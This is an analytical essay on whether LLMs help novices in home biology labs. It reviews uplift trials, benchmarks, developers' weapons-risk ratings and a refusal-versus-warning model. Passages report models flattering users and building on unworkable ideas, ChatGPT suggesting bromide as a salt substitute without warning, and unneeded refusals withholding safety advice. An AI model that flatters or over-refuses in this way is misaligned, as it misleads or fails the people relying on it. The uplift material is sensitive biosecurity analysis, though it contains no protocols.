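Zhang and colleagues found a far bigger effect in a study that involved no lab work. They gave 57 novices hard biology problems from eight collections. Some were multiple-choice questions and others were long design or programming tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, psychology and film answered the written questions, sometimes with LLMs and sometimes without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single computing task, either with LLMs or without them.

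Accuracy was about 5% among novices with only the internet and a little over 17% among those with LLMs, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's headline figure, "4.16 times as accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Six of the eight collections depended on the same ten people, who were not a random sample of any population, so the result is less general than the narrow interval suggests.

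On questions about practical work with human pathogens, novices scored 41% with LLMs and 10% without them, while experts without LLMs scored 31%. The comparison with experts is slightly unfair because they had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90. Still, LLMs can help a novice match a specialist on such questions, and that kind of help did not exist in 2021.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a set of questions about molecular biology techniques, models alone scored 49%, while novices with LLMs scored 25%. Many participants evidently saw the right answer and rejected it, or never asked in a way that produced it. More than four in five tried to check the models' answers, and about half had doubts when two models disagreed. Checking works badly for someone who cannot tell which source is right.

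LLMs gave no advantage on the longest task, a design problem in virology, where people without them scored 58% and people with them 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start. This suggests that much of an LLM's value lies in finding and explaining the right source, and that it adds little for someone who already has one, such as a hobbyist following a good published guide. The comparison is shaky, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants.

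Participants were also badly overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, those with LLMs were right about 45% of the time and those without about 35%. LLMs brought confidence closer to accuracy, but a beginner with an LLM who goes ahead whenever he feels sure would still be wrong more than half the time.

### Why the results diverge

LLM assistance produced a threefold gain on tests but a gain of perhaps 40% at the bench. Tacit knowledge is surely part of the reason, and *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, concludes that the mental barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation very well, though. LLMs seemed to help most clearly with cell culture, which requires clean handling and a trained eye, and gave no visible advantage in cloning, where much of the difficulty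 is choosing the right design and materials. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent wrong advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle.

Clumsiness alone could not have produced the gap anyway. Suppose success requires knowing what to do, with probability k, and then doing it properly, with probability m, and that these are independent. Then

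chance of success = k × m

If an LLM makes k three and a half times as large, the chance of success also becomes three and a half times as large. Clumsiness (a low m) makes both groups fail more often but doesn't change the ratio between their success rates. The trial makes a ratio above 2.6 unlikely, so the LLM users' advantage in knowledge was probably smaller in the laboratory than on the tests.

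Time and feedback would shrink the advantage of using an LLM. Someone who answers a test question gets one attempt, usually within an hour or two, and doesn't find out whether the answer was right. The internet group in the laboratory had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, and could see from dead cells when they had made a mistake. With that much practice, people can learn most of what a chatbot would have told them on the first day. This would also explain why the LLM group's advantage in cell culture was clearer in speed than in success rate.

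The measured benefit of AI also depends on the difficulty of the task. Zhang and colleagues chose problems so hard that people with the internet got about one in twenty right, which left plenty of room for improvement. Many videos teach basic laboratory techniques, and 55.3% of the internet group managed cell culture without AI, so no help could have raised that success rate by a factor of more than 1/0.553, or about 1.8.

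In a test question, an expert has also already described the problem. A beginner at the bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it without knowing the vocabulary, and recognise a bad answer. A photograph would often help, but 40% of the LLM group never uploaded one. The images in tests are also unusually clean. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, notes that existing tests rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

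Finally, mistakes accumulate at the bench in a way that they do not on a test. A wrong answer to one question costs one mark, but one wrong material can ruin everything that follows. If a plan depends on seven choices and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole plan is right only

0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

of the time. A model with an excellent test score could therefore still give a beginner a faulty plan every other time. The same arithmetic means that a modest improvement in the model matters a lot, since at 98% per choice the whole plan would be right 87% of the time.

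### People with some experience

No later wet-lab trial seems to have compared AI with the internet on this scale. Active Site intends to repeat its trial and suggests that the method could extend to more skilled people, such as PhD students. So far, researchers have tested AI help for experienced biologists mainly on written plans and predictions, and nobody appears to have published a trial measuring how AI affects their work at the bench.

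The omission matters because many amateurs, such as the community laboratory users with advanced degrees, are not complete novices. They know the vocabulary, can spot a foolish answer and can ask sensible follow-up questions, so they might get much more out of an LLM than the trial's participants did. But they also have less to learn about basic technique, where LLMs helped most clearly. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

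*From Protocol to Pipette* raises another untested possibility, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and pays trained staff or a robotic laboratory to carry it out. The commentary is about deliberate misuse, and this arrangement would spare an attacker much of the practical difficulty. It would also reduce the risk of accidents at home, because professionals would handle the material, as they did with the dog's cancer vaccine. A home accident is more likely with someone who studied biology at university for two years, has forgotten half of it, and relies on a chatbot for the rest.

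## Do newer models help beginners more?

Newer models probably help beginners more than the models of mid-2025 did, but nobody has published a bench trial that measures the difference. The main reason to expect a difference is that bad advice, as well as clumsiness, held people back in the Active Site trial. Rodriguez and colleagues, of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, used the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to find out where each attempt at molecular cloning went wrong.

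### Where the cloning attempts failed

The trial's records seemed to show that practical skill was the obstacle. Of the 77 people in the LLM group, 60 requested materials, and the researchers recorded that 56 of them asked for the right ones. Only 12 made the correct product, so nearly four in five of those who knew what to use seemed unable to carry out the work.

Many of the 56, however, had requested several pieces of DNA, with the right ones merely among them. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked which pieces each person had used in their last attempt, and the picture changed:

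| Outcome | People | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 22% |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 | 35% |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 | 5% |
| Had a workable plan but failed at the bench | 17 | 22% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 16% |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Success at the hands-on step may therefore have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original records implied. Because the group was so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 26% to 59%. The 29 may also have been more skilled overall than the other participants, in which case 41% is too high for a typical beginner.

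Suppose the models had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and that they had all been as good at the bench as those 29. The expected number of successes would then have been

60 × 12/29 ≈ 25 people, or 32% of the group

That is twice the actual rate, and well above the internet group's 18%. If the 31 people with faulty plans had been only half as likely as the others to succeed in the lab, the total would have been about 18 people, or 24%. Better advice could have turned a slight disadvantage in cloning into a clear advantage, though most people would still not have finished.

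Some wrong choices may have come from participants misreading good answers or asking poor questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse on low-quality prompts than newer models do. This matters because beginners often don't know which details to include.

Most of these mistakes posed little risk of an accident. Using the wrong piece of harmless DNA, for example, wastes time but doesn't injure anyone. Better design advice would raise h, the chance of reaching a hazardous stage, mainly for amateurs who want to alter an organism. It wouldn't help someone who only grows microbes swabbed from a drain, because that involves no design.

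### Better answers to old questions

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in the transcripts. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong genetic sequences.

However, newer models' better answers to old questions don't show how people would perform in a new trial. A person with a better model would ask different follow-up questions, might check its answers less, and would still have to do the work by hand. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that future trials could find greater uplift, and their evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

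Test scores have improved too, but they have been poor predictors of how people perform in the laboratory. The best-known test in this area is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* explains that each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test covers knowledge that is important for competent laboratory work and hard to find through web searches. About three dozen leading experts each answered some of the questions and averaged 22%.

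In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR. That summer, people using AI models of about the same generation gained no clear advantage in Active Site's laboratory. The experts' own score of 22% is another reason for caution in treating test results as a measure of laboratory skill, because most virologists can do their jobs despite scoring so low.

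Later models have scored higher still. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48%, and *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives 57% for that model. Hindustan Times puts the latest models at 55% to 61%, on a par with teams of top virologists, but says that novices who took the test with the help of LLMs scored only 28%. Part of the gap may exist because the novices used older models. The rest comes from how people and models interact, and a better model closes it only if people find it easier to question and easier to believe when it is right.

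Scores also depend on how tidy the questions are. *LABBench2* (2026), a test of AI systems on biology research, asks for open-ended answers and often requires a system to find a source or read a file. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the matching parts of its predecessor. Questions from a beginner working at home are even less tidy when he doesn't know what his culture should look like.

Few professionals seem to think AI helps most at the bench. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1% in the wet lab. The published answers add up to 89%, which suggests that each person chose only one area, so the others may still find AI useful in the wet lab. A hobbyist might also value a chatbot more than professionals do, because he has no colleagues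 to ask.

### How long does bench skill take to learn?

If better advice removes most design errors, beginners still lack tacit knowledge, and researchers disagree about how much of an obstacle that is. Their debate is about people who want to make weapons, but much of it also applies to hobbyists.

Sceptics argue that laboratory skill is slow to acquire and that much of it is held by teams, whose members correct one another and pass on unwritten tricks. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has compiled oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, adds in Hindustan Times that a user who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Better models give bad advice less often, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot because people check less when a source is usually right.

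In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, a SecureBio essay of October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak reply that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate how long each skill takes to learn, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The last column below applies their estimates to accidents.

| Skill | Time to learn | Bearing on accidents |
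|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without | More than enough to grow something harmful |
| Running a protocol in order without missing steps | Weeks to months | Leads to longer and more ambitious work |
| Spotting known problems, such as contamination | Weeks to months | Helps a person notice that the wrong thing is growing |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years | Needed to judge whether a home substitute is safe |
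| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years | Seldom needed to cause an accident or prevent one |

Jia and colleagues argue that training materials are easy to find, that people become competent within weeks, and that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error. They cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences American institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a contest to engineer biological systems. These numbers show that many people can learn the skills, but not that they can learn them alone. Most degree students have instructors and iGEM entrants work in teams, which somewhat supports the sceptics.

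The Active Site trial is a better check, and it supports both sides. After eight weeks, 78% of the internet group could pipette accurately and 55% had managed cell culture, so a few weeks is about right for many people to learn these techniques. But only 12% had produced the virus, and everyone had worked in a stocked laboratory with safety officers nearby. The two sides are also partly discussing different things, since Ouagrham-Gormley studied whole weapons programmes and Jia and colleagues focus mostly on the basic techniques a beginner learns first.

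For accidents, the skills that can be learned quickly matter most. Harm can come long before an experiment succeeds, and bacteria will grow even for someone with no technique. A protocol that tolerates mistakes does not protect the person running it, since a splash may infect them without ruining the experiment.

The table also suggests that a beginner spends some time able to grow things but not yet able to tell when a culture has gone wrong. The length of this risky period is

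w = t₂ − t₁

where t₁ is the time it takes him to grow a culture reliably and t₂ the time it takes him to recognise a contaminated one. If those take two weeks and ten weeks, the period lasts eight weeks. An LLM that cut only t₁, to one week, would lengthen it to nine. If the LLM also helped him recognise contamination by the sixth week, the period would shrink to five. The trial's LLM users succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, but nobody has published a measurement of how quickly either group learned to recognise a contaminated culture.

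Newer models may well be better at judging a photograph, but that helps only if the beginner thinks to send one. The beginner would also need to remember that a photograph cannot reliably show whether a culture is dangerous.

### Experts with and without AI

The written tests of AI help for trained biologists mostly involved plans for weapons or for work with viruses. Early tests found little or no clear benefit from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI trial with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet, too small to rule out chance. In a RAND exercise, any difference in viability between plans people wrote with and without LLMs was within the margin of error.

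OpenAI's participants were half experts and half students. GPT-4 raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and by 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the pattern is consistent with models helping people more when they already know the subject. That would increase the concern about amateurs with some university training in biology, who can ask a model good questions but may not know how to work safely.

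Anthropic's more recent trials found larger effects. *CB Threat Models*, from the same set of summaries as *Section 2*, says that the participants were biologists with doctorate-level training but no weapons expertise. Those with a model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Hindustan Times reports that the group with a model also worked much faster, but that every protocol they wrote for a complex virology experiment still contained errors that would have made it fail.

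*Section 2* reports an average of 5.6 critical failures per protocol with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the later Opus 4.6, and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Progress was uneven, although different participants or chance could explain why the count rose before it fell.

A critical failure in these trials is a flaw that stops the experiment from working. It need not hurt anyone, and it may even protect a beginner if it stops him early enough. A rough model shows what happens as such flaws become rarer. Let m be the average number of critical flaws in a plan and f the fraction of the work that comes before a certain point. If flaws fall independently and evenly along the plan, and nobody repairs them, then

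chance of getting that far = e^(−f × m)

Using the figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview gives:

| Point in the work | 6.6 flaws on average | 4.3 flaws on average |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the way (f = 0.1) | 52% | 65% |
| Three-tenths of the way (f = 0.3) | 14% | 28% |
| The end (f = 1) | 0.1% | 1.4% |

The chance of finishing rises tenfold but remains tiny, so a trial that counted only finished experiments would probably show no change. The chance of getting three-tenths of the way doubles, so if the hazard begins there, h doubles too, even though almost nobody finishes. If the hazard begins a tenth of the way in, h rises by only about a quarter, because many people already got that far.

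The real numbers will differ, because people fix some flaws along the way and a hobbyist's project is usually simpler than complex virology. Still, the hazard in most home biology comes early, when something starts to grow. Newer models may therefore raise the risk from ordinary bacterial cultures less than the risk from longer projects, where beginners used to get stuck before making anything that could infect them.

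### What developers say about weapons

Developers became more cautious in 2025. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 concluded that the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Google also strengthened their safeguards that year because they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. In December, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from pieces of genetic material. All of these findings are about deliberate misuse rather than accidents, and the three companies said only that they could not rule out this level of help, not that they had found it.

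Anthropic now sorts its models into two categories. CB-1 means a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make, obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons, while CB-2 concerns new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, puts the model in CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 in the company's tests and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model out of CB-2.

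The CB-2 result is not very reassuring about home accidents, because it concerns whether a model can replace scarce experts, and people can catch an infection from a flask without expert help. CB-1 is more relevant, since a model that can help someone with basic training produce a known pathogen can presumably explain how to grow less dangerous bacteria. But a weapon also requires someone to obtain a dangerous organism, make enough of it and spread it. A hobbyist who wants to make yogurt or glowing bacteria attempts none of that, so we can infer very little about their risk from the rating.

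The weaknesses may be a better guide to accidents than the category is. According to *CB Threat Models*, Mythos Preview tended to over-engineer, preferring complicated approaches to practical ones, and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on another Anthropic model, reports that the company found that model too prone to over-engineering. Someone working at home might give up on an elaborate plan because it is too expensive, or might skip the steps he can't afford, including the ones that keep him safe.

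Anthropic's evaluators also found that its models often encouraged and built on an expert's unworkable idea when they should have suggested a different one. A beginner may not recognise this flattery as an expert can, and may take it as permission to do something risky at home.

Most of these judgments come from companies assessing their own products. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, asked the company to develop new CB-2 tests with outside parties, run more trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced its latest automated CB-2 test in May 2026. An older test may miss what newer models can do.

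Most amateurs may not use the newest or strongest model. They may well choose a cheaper one or keep one they are used to, so improvements in the best models can take a while to reach home laboratories. In June, Anthropic judged that its mid-range Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though the company was uncertain about this.

Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* says will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its stated aims are to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. These aims do not cover accidents among amateurs, but the lab could study them cheaply by recording what goes wrong when beginners work with harmless organisms.

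Active Site had planned to publish the repeat of its trial later in 2026. Torres said researchers still lacked good data on whether AI helps experienced laboratory workers most or people skilled at using the models. The models will probably have improved again by the time the results come out. Four new frontier models with better biological capabilities appeared in the six months it took to publish the first trial.

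## Does AI advice make amateur work safer or more dangerous?

AI advice could make amateur work safer or more dangerous, and no trial of AI help with lab work seems to have measured which. Hong and colleagues give no figures for injuries, spills or broken safety rules in either group, even in their appendices, though some may have occurred. Active Site's safety officers were there throughout, so someone probably knows of any incidents, and a count for each group would still be worth publishing.

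Observers at Los Alamos also made sure that the ten volunteers there followed basic safety rules. But the results Romero-Severson and colleagues report are about completed steps and how people used the AI.

The closest thing to a safety measure in the larger trial is a daily questionnaire about workload, which recorded how people felt but not whether they spilled anything. In the last week, the average score for time pressure was 4.0 with LLMs and 4.1 without, and for frustration it was 4.1 with LLMs and 4.5 without. Rushed and frustrated people probably make more mistakes, so these scores give no sign that LLMs made anyone careless.

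### More progress, fewer attempts

The main reason to expect more accidents is that beginners who would otherwise give up may keep working, which gives them more chances to infect themselves. LLM users in the Active Site trial were 1.17 times as likely to succeed in keeping living cells multiplying. If AI increased the number of hazardous cultures grown at home by the same factor, the chance of an accident with each culture would have to fall by about 15% (1 − 1/1.17) to keep the total number of accidents the same. Success also tends to lead to more work, because a hobbyist who has grown one thing will usually want to grow another.

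However, LLM users needed fewer attempts, which gave them fewer chances to spill or splash something. Those who passed the pipetting test typically took five attempts, compared with eight for internet users.

To see how these effects trade off, imagine a project in two stages, with the trial's figures for cell culture and virus production standing in for them. Internet users make four attempts at the first stage, and 55.3% get through it. LLM users make three, and 68.8% get through. Everyone who gets through makes two attempts at the second stage, which was typical of those who succeeded in both groups. If an attempt at the second stage is r times as dangerous as one at the first, the average danger per person, measured in first-stage attempts, is

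internet only: 4 + 0.553 × 2r

with an LLM: 3 + 0.688 × 2r

The two risks are equal when r is about 3.7. The LLM user runs less risk below that value because he fails less often, and more risk above it because he is more likely to reach the dangerous part. For someone who grows a harmless strain and then makes it glow, r is around 1, so AI lowers the risk. For someone who practises on a harmless strain and then moves on to a pathogen, r could be in the hundreds.

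This calculation assumes that people who failed made as many attempts as people who succeeded, and that the advice did not change how carefully anyone worked. The second assumption is more doubtful, because an LLM can recommend the right gloves, explain why a culture smells odd, or tell someone to drop the project.

### How much do models know about laboratory safety?

Whether such advice prevents accidents depends partly on how good it is. In *LabSafety Bench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models with 765 multiple-choice questions about topics such as protective equipment, waste and emergencies. They also described 404 laboratory scenes and asked the models either to list the hazards or to predict the result of a particular unsafe action. GPT-4o drafted many of the questions, and human experts checked them.

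The best scores were 87% on the text-only multiple-choice questions and 86% on predicting consequences, but only 68% on listing hazards. So a beginner who describes what he is about to do will usually be told what could go wrong. If he only asks what to watch out for, the answer may leave out about a third of the hazards, and he won't be able to tell which ones are missing.

The models were best at naming common hazards, with an average score of 70%, and worst at naming the mistakes people might make with their equipment, with 53%. In one scene, students heated flammable solvents in open containers. GPT-4o repeatedly mentioned the danger of fire but left out burns from the hot containers and the effects of breathing the vapour. Even the best models were also weaker on multiple-choice questions about radiation, electricity and the use of equipment, which are the main dangers of a hobby fusor.

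Longer answers included more of the hazards. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked first at listing hazards, but it lost its lead over GPT-4o when the researchers had every model list the same number. But a long list helps only if someone reads it, and the Los Alamos volunteers complained that sifting through o1's very detailed answers slowed the work.

When Zhou and colleagues let models look things up before answering, most did worse, perhaps because general safety text distracted them from the details of the scene. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary on the study, highlights this result because looking things up is an obvious way to make a model's advice more reliable. Extra training worked better. The researchers trained a small open model on hazard questions, and it nearly matched the far larger DeepSeek-R1 on that part of the test.

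Those models are now old. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 164 tasks, using photographs that a robot took at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood (a ventilated enclosure). The models answered multiple-choice questions and also took an open-ended test, in which they had to find the hazards, explain the risk and plan what to do. The correct plan was to stop and alert someone if the danger was moderate, or to refuse and give the reason if it was in the most severe category.

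| | Multiple choice (%) | Freer safety test (%) | Serious dangers judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 87.3 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.9 | 48.6 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 67.1 |

GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-4o on the more open-ended test but slightly worse at judging serious dangers, and it seems to have underestimated the danger every time it misjudged one. Its plans scored nearly as well as people's on average (86.6 against 88.4), but only 50% of them passed, compared with 85.4% of people's. A likely explanation is that one unsafe step can fail an otherwise good plan.

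GPT-5.2 scored 91.5% on multiple-choice questions about causes and consequences but only 69.3% on questions about what was in the photographs, so its weakness was more in interpreting images than in knowledge. Developers have released stronger models since March, which may interpret photographs better. The test was also designed for laboratory robots, and a person in the room can notice things that a photograph doesn't show.

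For a hobbyist, the fair comparison is with what he would notice alone. Let b be the share of hazards he would spot unaided and c the share that the model lists. If the two are independent, together they find

1 − (1 − b)(1 − c)

If a beginner would spot 40% of the hazards alone (b, a guess) and the list catches 68% (c), he finds 81% by using both. If he relies only on the list, he still finds 68%, more than he would have found alone. A trained biologist who would have spotted 85% alone does worse by relying only on the list. Blind trust in a hazard list is therefore a bigger problem for skilled people than for beginners, unless the list persuades a nervous beginner to go ahead with something he would otherwise have dropped.

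### The red button

General safety knowledge also has to be adapted to the actual room and equipment. ChatGPT's instructions to Los Alamos volunteers included pressing a red button on machines that didn't have one, probably because the instructions were based on what laboratory machines are generally like. This version of ChatGPT accepted video, so a camera is probably not enough to prevent such mistakes. Volunteers also found the audio and video distracting and mostly went back to reading text.

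A model that receives only text has no information about a home laboratory except what the person types. A beginner may not mention that the bench is also the dinner table, that his samples share a fridge with the milk, or that his flatmate is having chemotherapy, because he doesn't realise these things matter. A safety officer would notice the table and the fridge on walking in, and might ask about the flatmate's health.

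The mistake about the red button did little harm because anyone could see that there was no button. Mistakes about things people can't see are worse, because the user has no visible sign that the advice is wrong. Examples include false assurances from a model that a kitchen extractor fan will protect the user or that a quick wipe has made a surface safe.

### Bromide instead of salt

The best-known case of harm from a chatbot's advice involved diet rather than laboratory work. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a man who had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced it with sodium bromide bought online, which he ate for three months. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that he was 60 and arrived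 at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. He claimed that his neighbour was poisoning him, according to 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*.

*After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, a news account, reports that the man's bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and that he spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors never saw his conversations with ChatGPT, which probably involved version 3.5 or 4.0, so nobody can check what he asked or whether the answer included a warning. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning.

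An answer like that is partly true. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, such as cleaning, but not in food. A hobbyist in a home laboratory who can't get a material and asks what else would work could be misled in the same way. The substitute may suit the experiment and still be dangerous to breathe or touch. Someone who knew the subject would ask what the substitute was for before suggesting one.

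The case shows that a person can come to serious harm by following a chatbot's suggestion, or what he takes to be one. It can't show how often this happens, because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users by then, and doctors do not publish reports on people whom it warned against a bad idea. It also doesn't show that he would have been safe with a search engine. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) calls some of the headlines sensational and notes that people still get bromide poisoning from medicines and supplements, with no AI involved.

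According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, OpenAI first responded by pointing to its terms of service and said it was training its products to tell users to seek professional advice. Telling him to do so might well have helped here, since any doctor or pharmacist would have stopped him, but a home biologist may have no obvious professional to ask.

### Trust and agreement

People may also rely on answers more than they should. In a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame that Zhou and colleagues cite, more than 10% regularly used LLMs to design experiments, and more than 30% rated their trust in the suggestions at three or more out of five. Whether that is too much trust depends on the task. Three out of five is rather cautious for questions that GPT-4o gets right 87% of the time, but too high for a list that leaves out a third of the hazards.

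Experience corrects trust when mistakes have visible results. The Active Site participants who used LLMs came to think less of their help over eight weeks, presumably because cells died and cloning failed. Unsafe habits seldom give such feedback. Suppose that working without gloves carries a 1 in 200 chance of infection each time. The chance of doing it fifty times without falling ill is

0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

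Most people who follow this bad advice would therefore conclude from their own experience that it was fine.

Heavy use also adds up. The trial's LLM users sent an average of 23 prompts a day and attended about 37 sessions, which makes roughly 850 prompts each. If only one answer in a thousand contained a dangerous mistake, the chance of receiving at least one would be

1 − 0.999⁸⁵⁰ ≈ 57%

Videos and forum posts contain mistakes too, and the internet group will have come across some of them. But thousands of people see the same video, and one of them may point out the mistake in a comment, while usually only the person who asked sees a chatbot's answer.

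A model that agrees too readily makes amateur work more dangerous. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model flatter and agree with users. In 2026 Anthropic's evaluators still found models building on experts' unworkable ideas. A hobbyist who asks whether a kitchen is all right as long as he cleans up afterwards is suggesting the answer he wants, whereas the questions in a safety test are neutral. Researchers could easily measure the effect of this difference by adding a hopeful remark to each *LabSafety Bench* scene and checking which hazards the model no longer lists.

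### Refusing and warning

A model can also err by saying too little. If it refuses to discuss a dangerous organism, the user may not learn that the organism spreads through the air, or that he should see a doctor about his fever. If he would have gone ahead anyway, the refusal withholds the warning without preventing the work.

Whether refusal is safer depends on how many people it stops. Let d be the share of people who give up after a refusal. Let u be how many times likelier help makes them to reach the hazardous stage, and let s be the chance of an accident there with the model's warnings, relative to the chance without them. Refusing leaves 1 − d of the original risk, and helping with warnings leaves u × s, so refusal is safer when

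d > 1 − u × s

The ratio from the cell culture milestone gives a u of 1.17. At that value, if warnings cut accidents by 30%, s is 0.7 and refusal is safer only if it stops more than 18% of people. If warnings cut accidents by 10%, refusal is safer even if it stops nobody, because the extra progress adds more risk than the warnings remove. Nobody seems to have measured d or s for home laboratories, but d is unlikely to be large, because a refused user can turn to a search engine or another model within a minute.

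A model can also withhold the protocol but still give the warning. The risk is then (1 − d) × s, which is lower than with either of the other responses if the warning reduces accidents and does not help the user do the work. *LABSHIELD* rewards a similar response, since its ideal refusal includes the safety reason.

Harm reduction programs give clean needles to people who inject drugs because many will inject whether or not anyone approves. The same reasoning applies well to people who inject unapproved peptides at home, because if an AI model refuses to discuss infection, they are left with whatever advice they find on Reddit.

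Critics can reply that safety details are sometimes the missing part of a protocol, and that someone who learns how to contain a dangerous organism may attempt work they had been too afraid to try. This objection is strong for detailed containment advice but weak for most other advice. It hardly helps an experiment succeed to tell someone to wash their hands, keep their phone off the bench or see a doctor after a splash, or to tell them that no spare room is suitable for the organism.

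The balance also depends on who would get hurt. If only the hobbyist is at risk, a model can reasonably give him a good deal of safety advice, even if this slightly helps his project. If the organism spreads between people, a small increase in the number of hobbyists who succeed could outweigh the benefit of preventing many splashes, so the model should give only the warning.

If Claude had kept refusing to help with the San Francisco fusor, Nazoordeen would have lost little safety information, because experienced builders had also warned him. A beginner whose only source of advice is the chatbot would lose much more.

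### A trial that would settle it

To find out which effect is larger, researchers could give novices the same harmless task, let half use an LLM and the internet and the other half only the internet, and count safety errors as well as successes. The room should look like a kitchen or garage, and participants should get no safety training beforehand, because a hobbyist gets none.

Studies that let people make laboratory mistakes are ethical only if nothing in the room can hurt anyone. Romero-Severson and colleagues sensibly require that no likely mistake be able to produce anything hazardous, even from harmless ingredients. They also recommend dividing the task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, so that everyone reaches the stages where errors matter most. They suggest using mislabelled samples to make a task harder, but these would also work as a planted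 hazard to see who notices.

A harmless dye that glows under ultraviolet light could replace the pathogen. After each session, staff would use an ultraviolet lamp to count the marks on hands, phones, taps and door handles. Raters who didn't know which group a person was in could watch video with the screens hidden and count other errors, such as eating at the bench or putting live waste in an ordinary bin.

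Counting errors instead of infections makes the trial small enough to be affordable. Suppose internet users average ten errors each, and researchers want a 90% chance of detecting a 20% difference. If errors occur independently, they would need about 47 people per group, or perhaps twice that if some people make many more errors than others. If the trial counted infections instead, and one internet user in a hundred caught one, it would need about 47,000 people per group, and infecting participants would also raise ethical problems.

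The researchers should report errors per hour and hours spent with the dyed material separately, because AI could lower one and raise the other. If LLM users made 20% fewer errors per hour than the internet group but worked with the material for 30% longer, they would make 4% more errors in total (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). A third group could use a model that withholds the protocol but answers every safety question, which would show how much the safety advice helps by itself.

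## Which safeguards prevent accidents as well as attacks?

Most safeguards against biological and nuclear weapons work by detecting a dangerous organism, a dangerous DNA sequence or a suspicious question. They stop careless hobbyists only if their projects involve one of these, and most home projects don't. The table shows how the main biological safeguards would affect three imaginary hobbyists, none of whom means any harm.

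| Safeguard | Grows whatever he swabs from a drain | Makes a harmless strain glow | Wants a dangerous pathogen out of curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI refusals and classifiers | No effect | No effect | Major chatbots should refuse |
| DNA order screening | No effect | Order goes through | Supplier should stop an order for its DNA |
| Rules on listed pathogens | No effect | No effect | Illegal to hold without approval |
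| UK and EU rules on genetic modification | Little or no effect | Must notify the regulator | Stricter rules if he modifies it |
| Community laboratory | Members can advise or stop him | Members can supervise | Laboratory should refuse |

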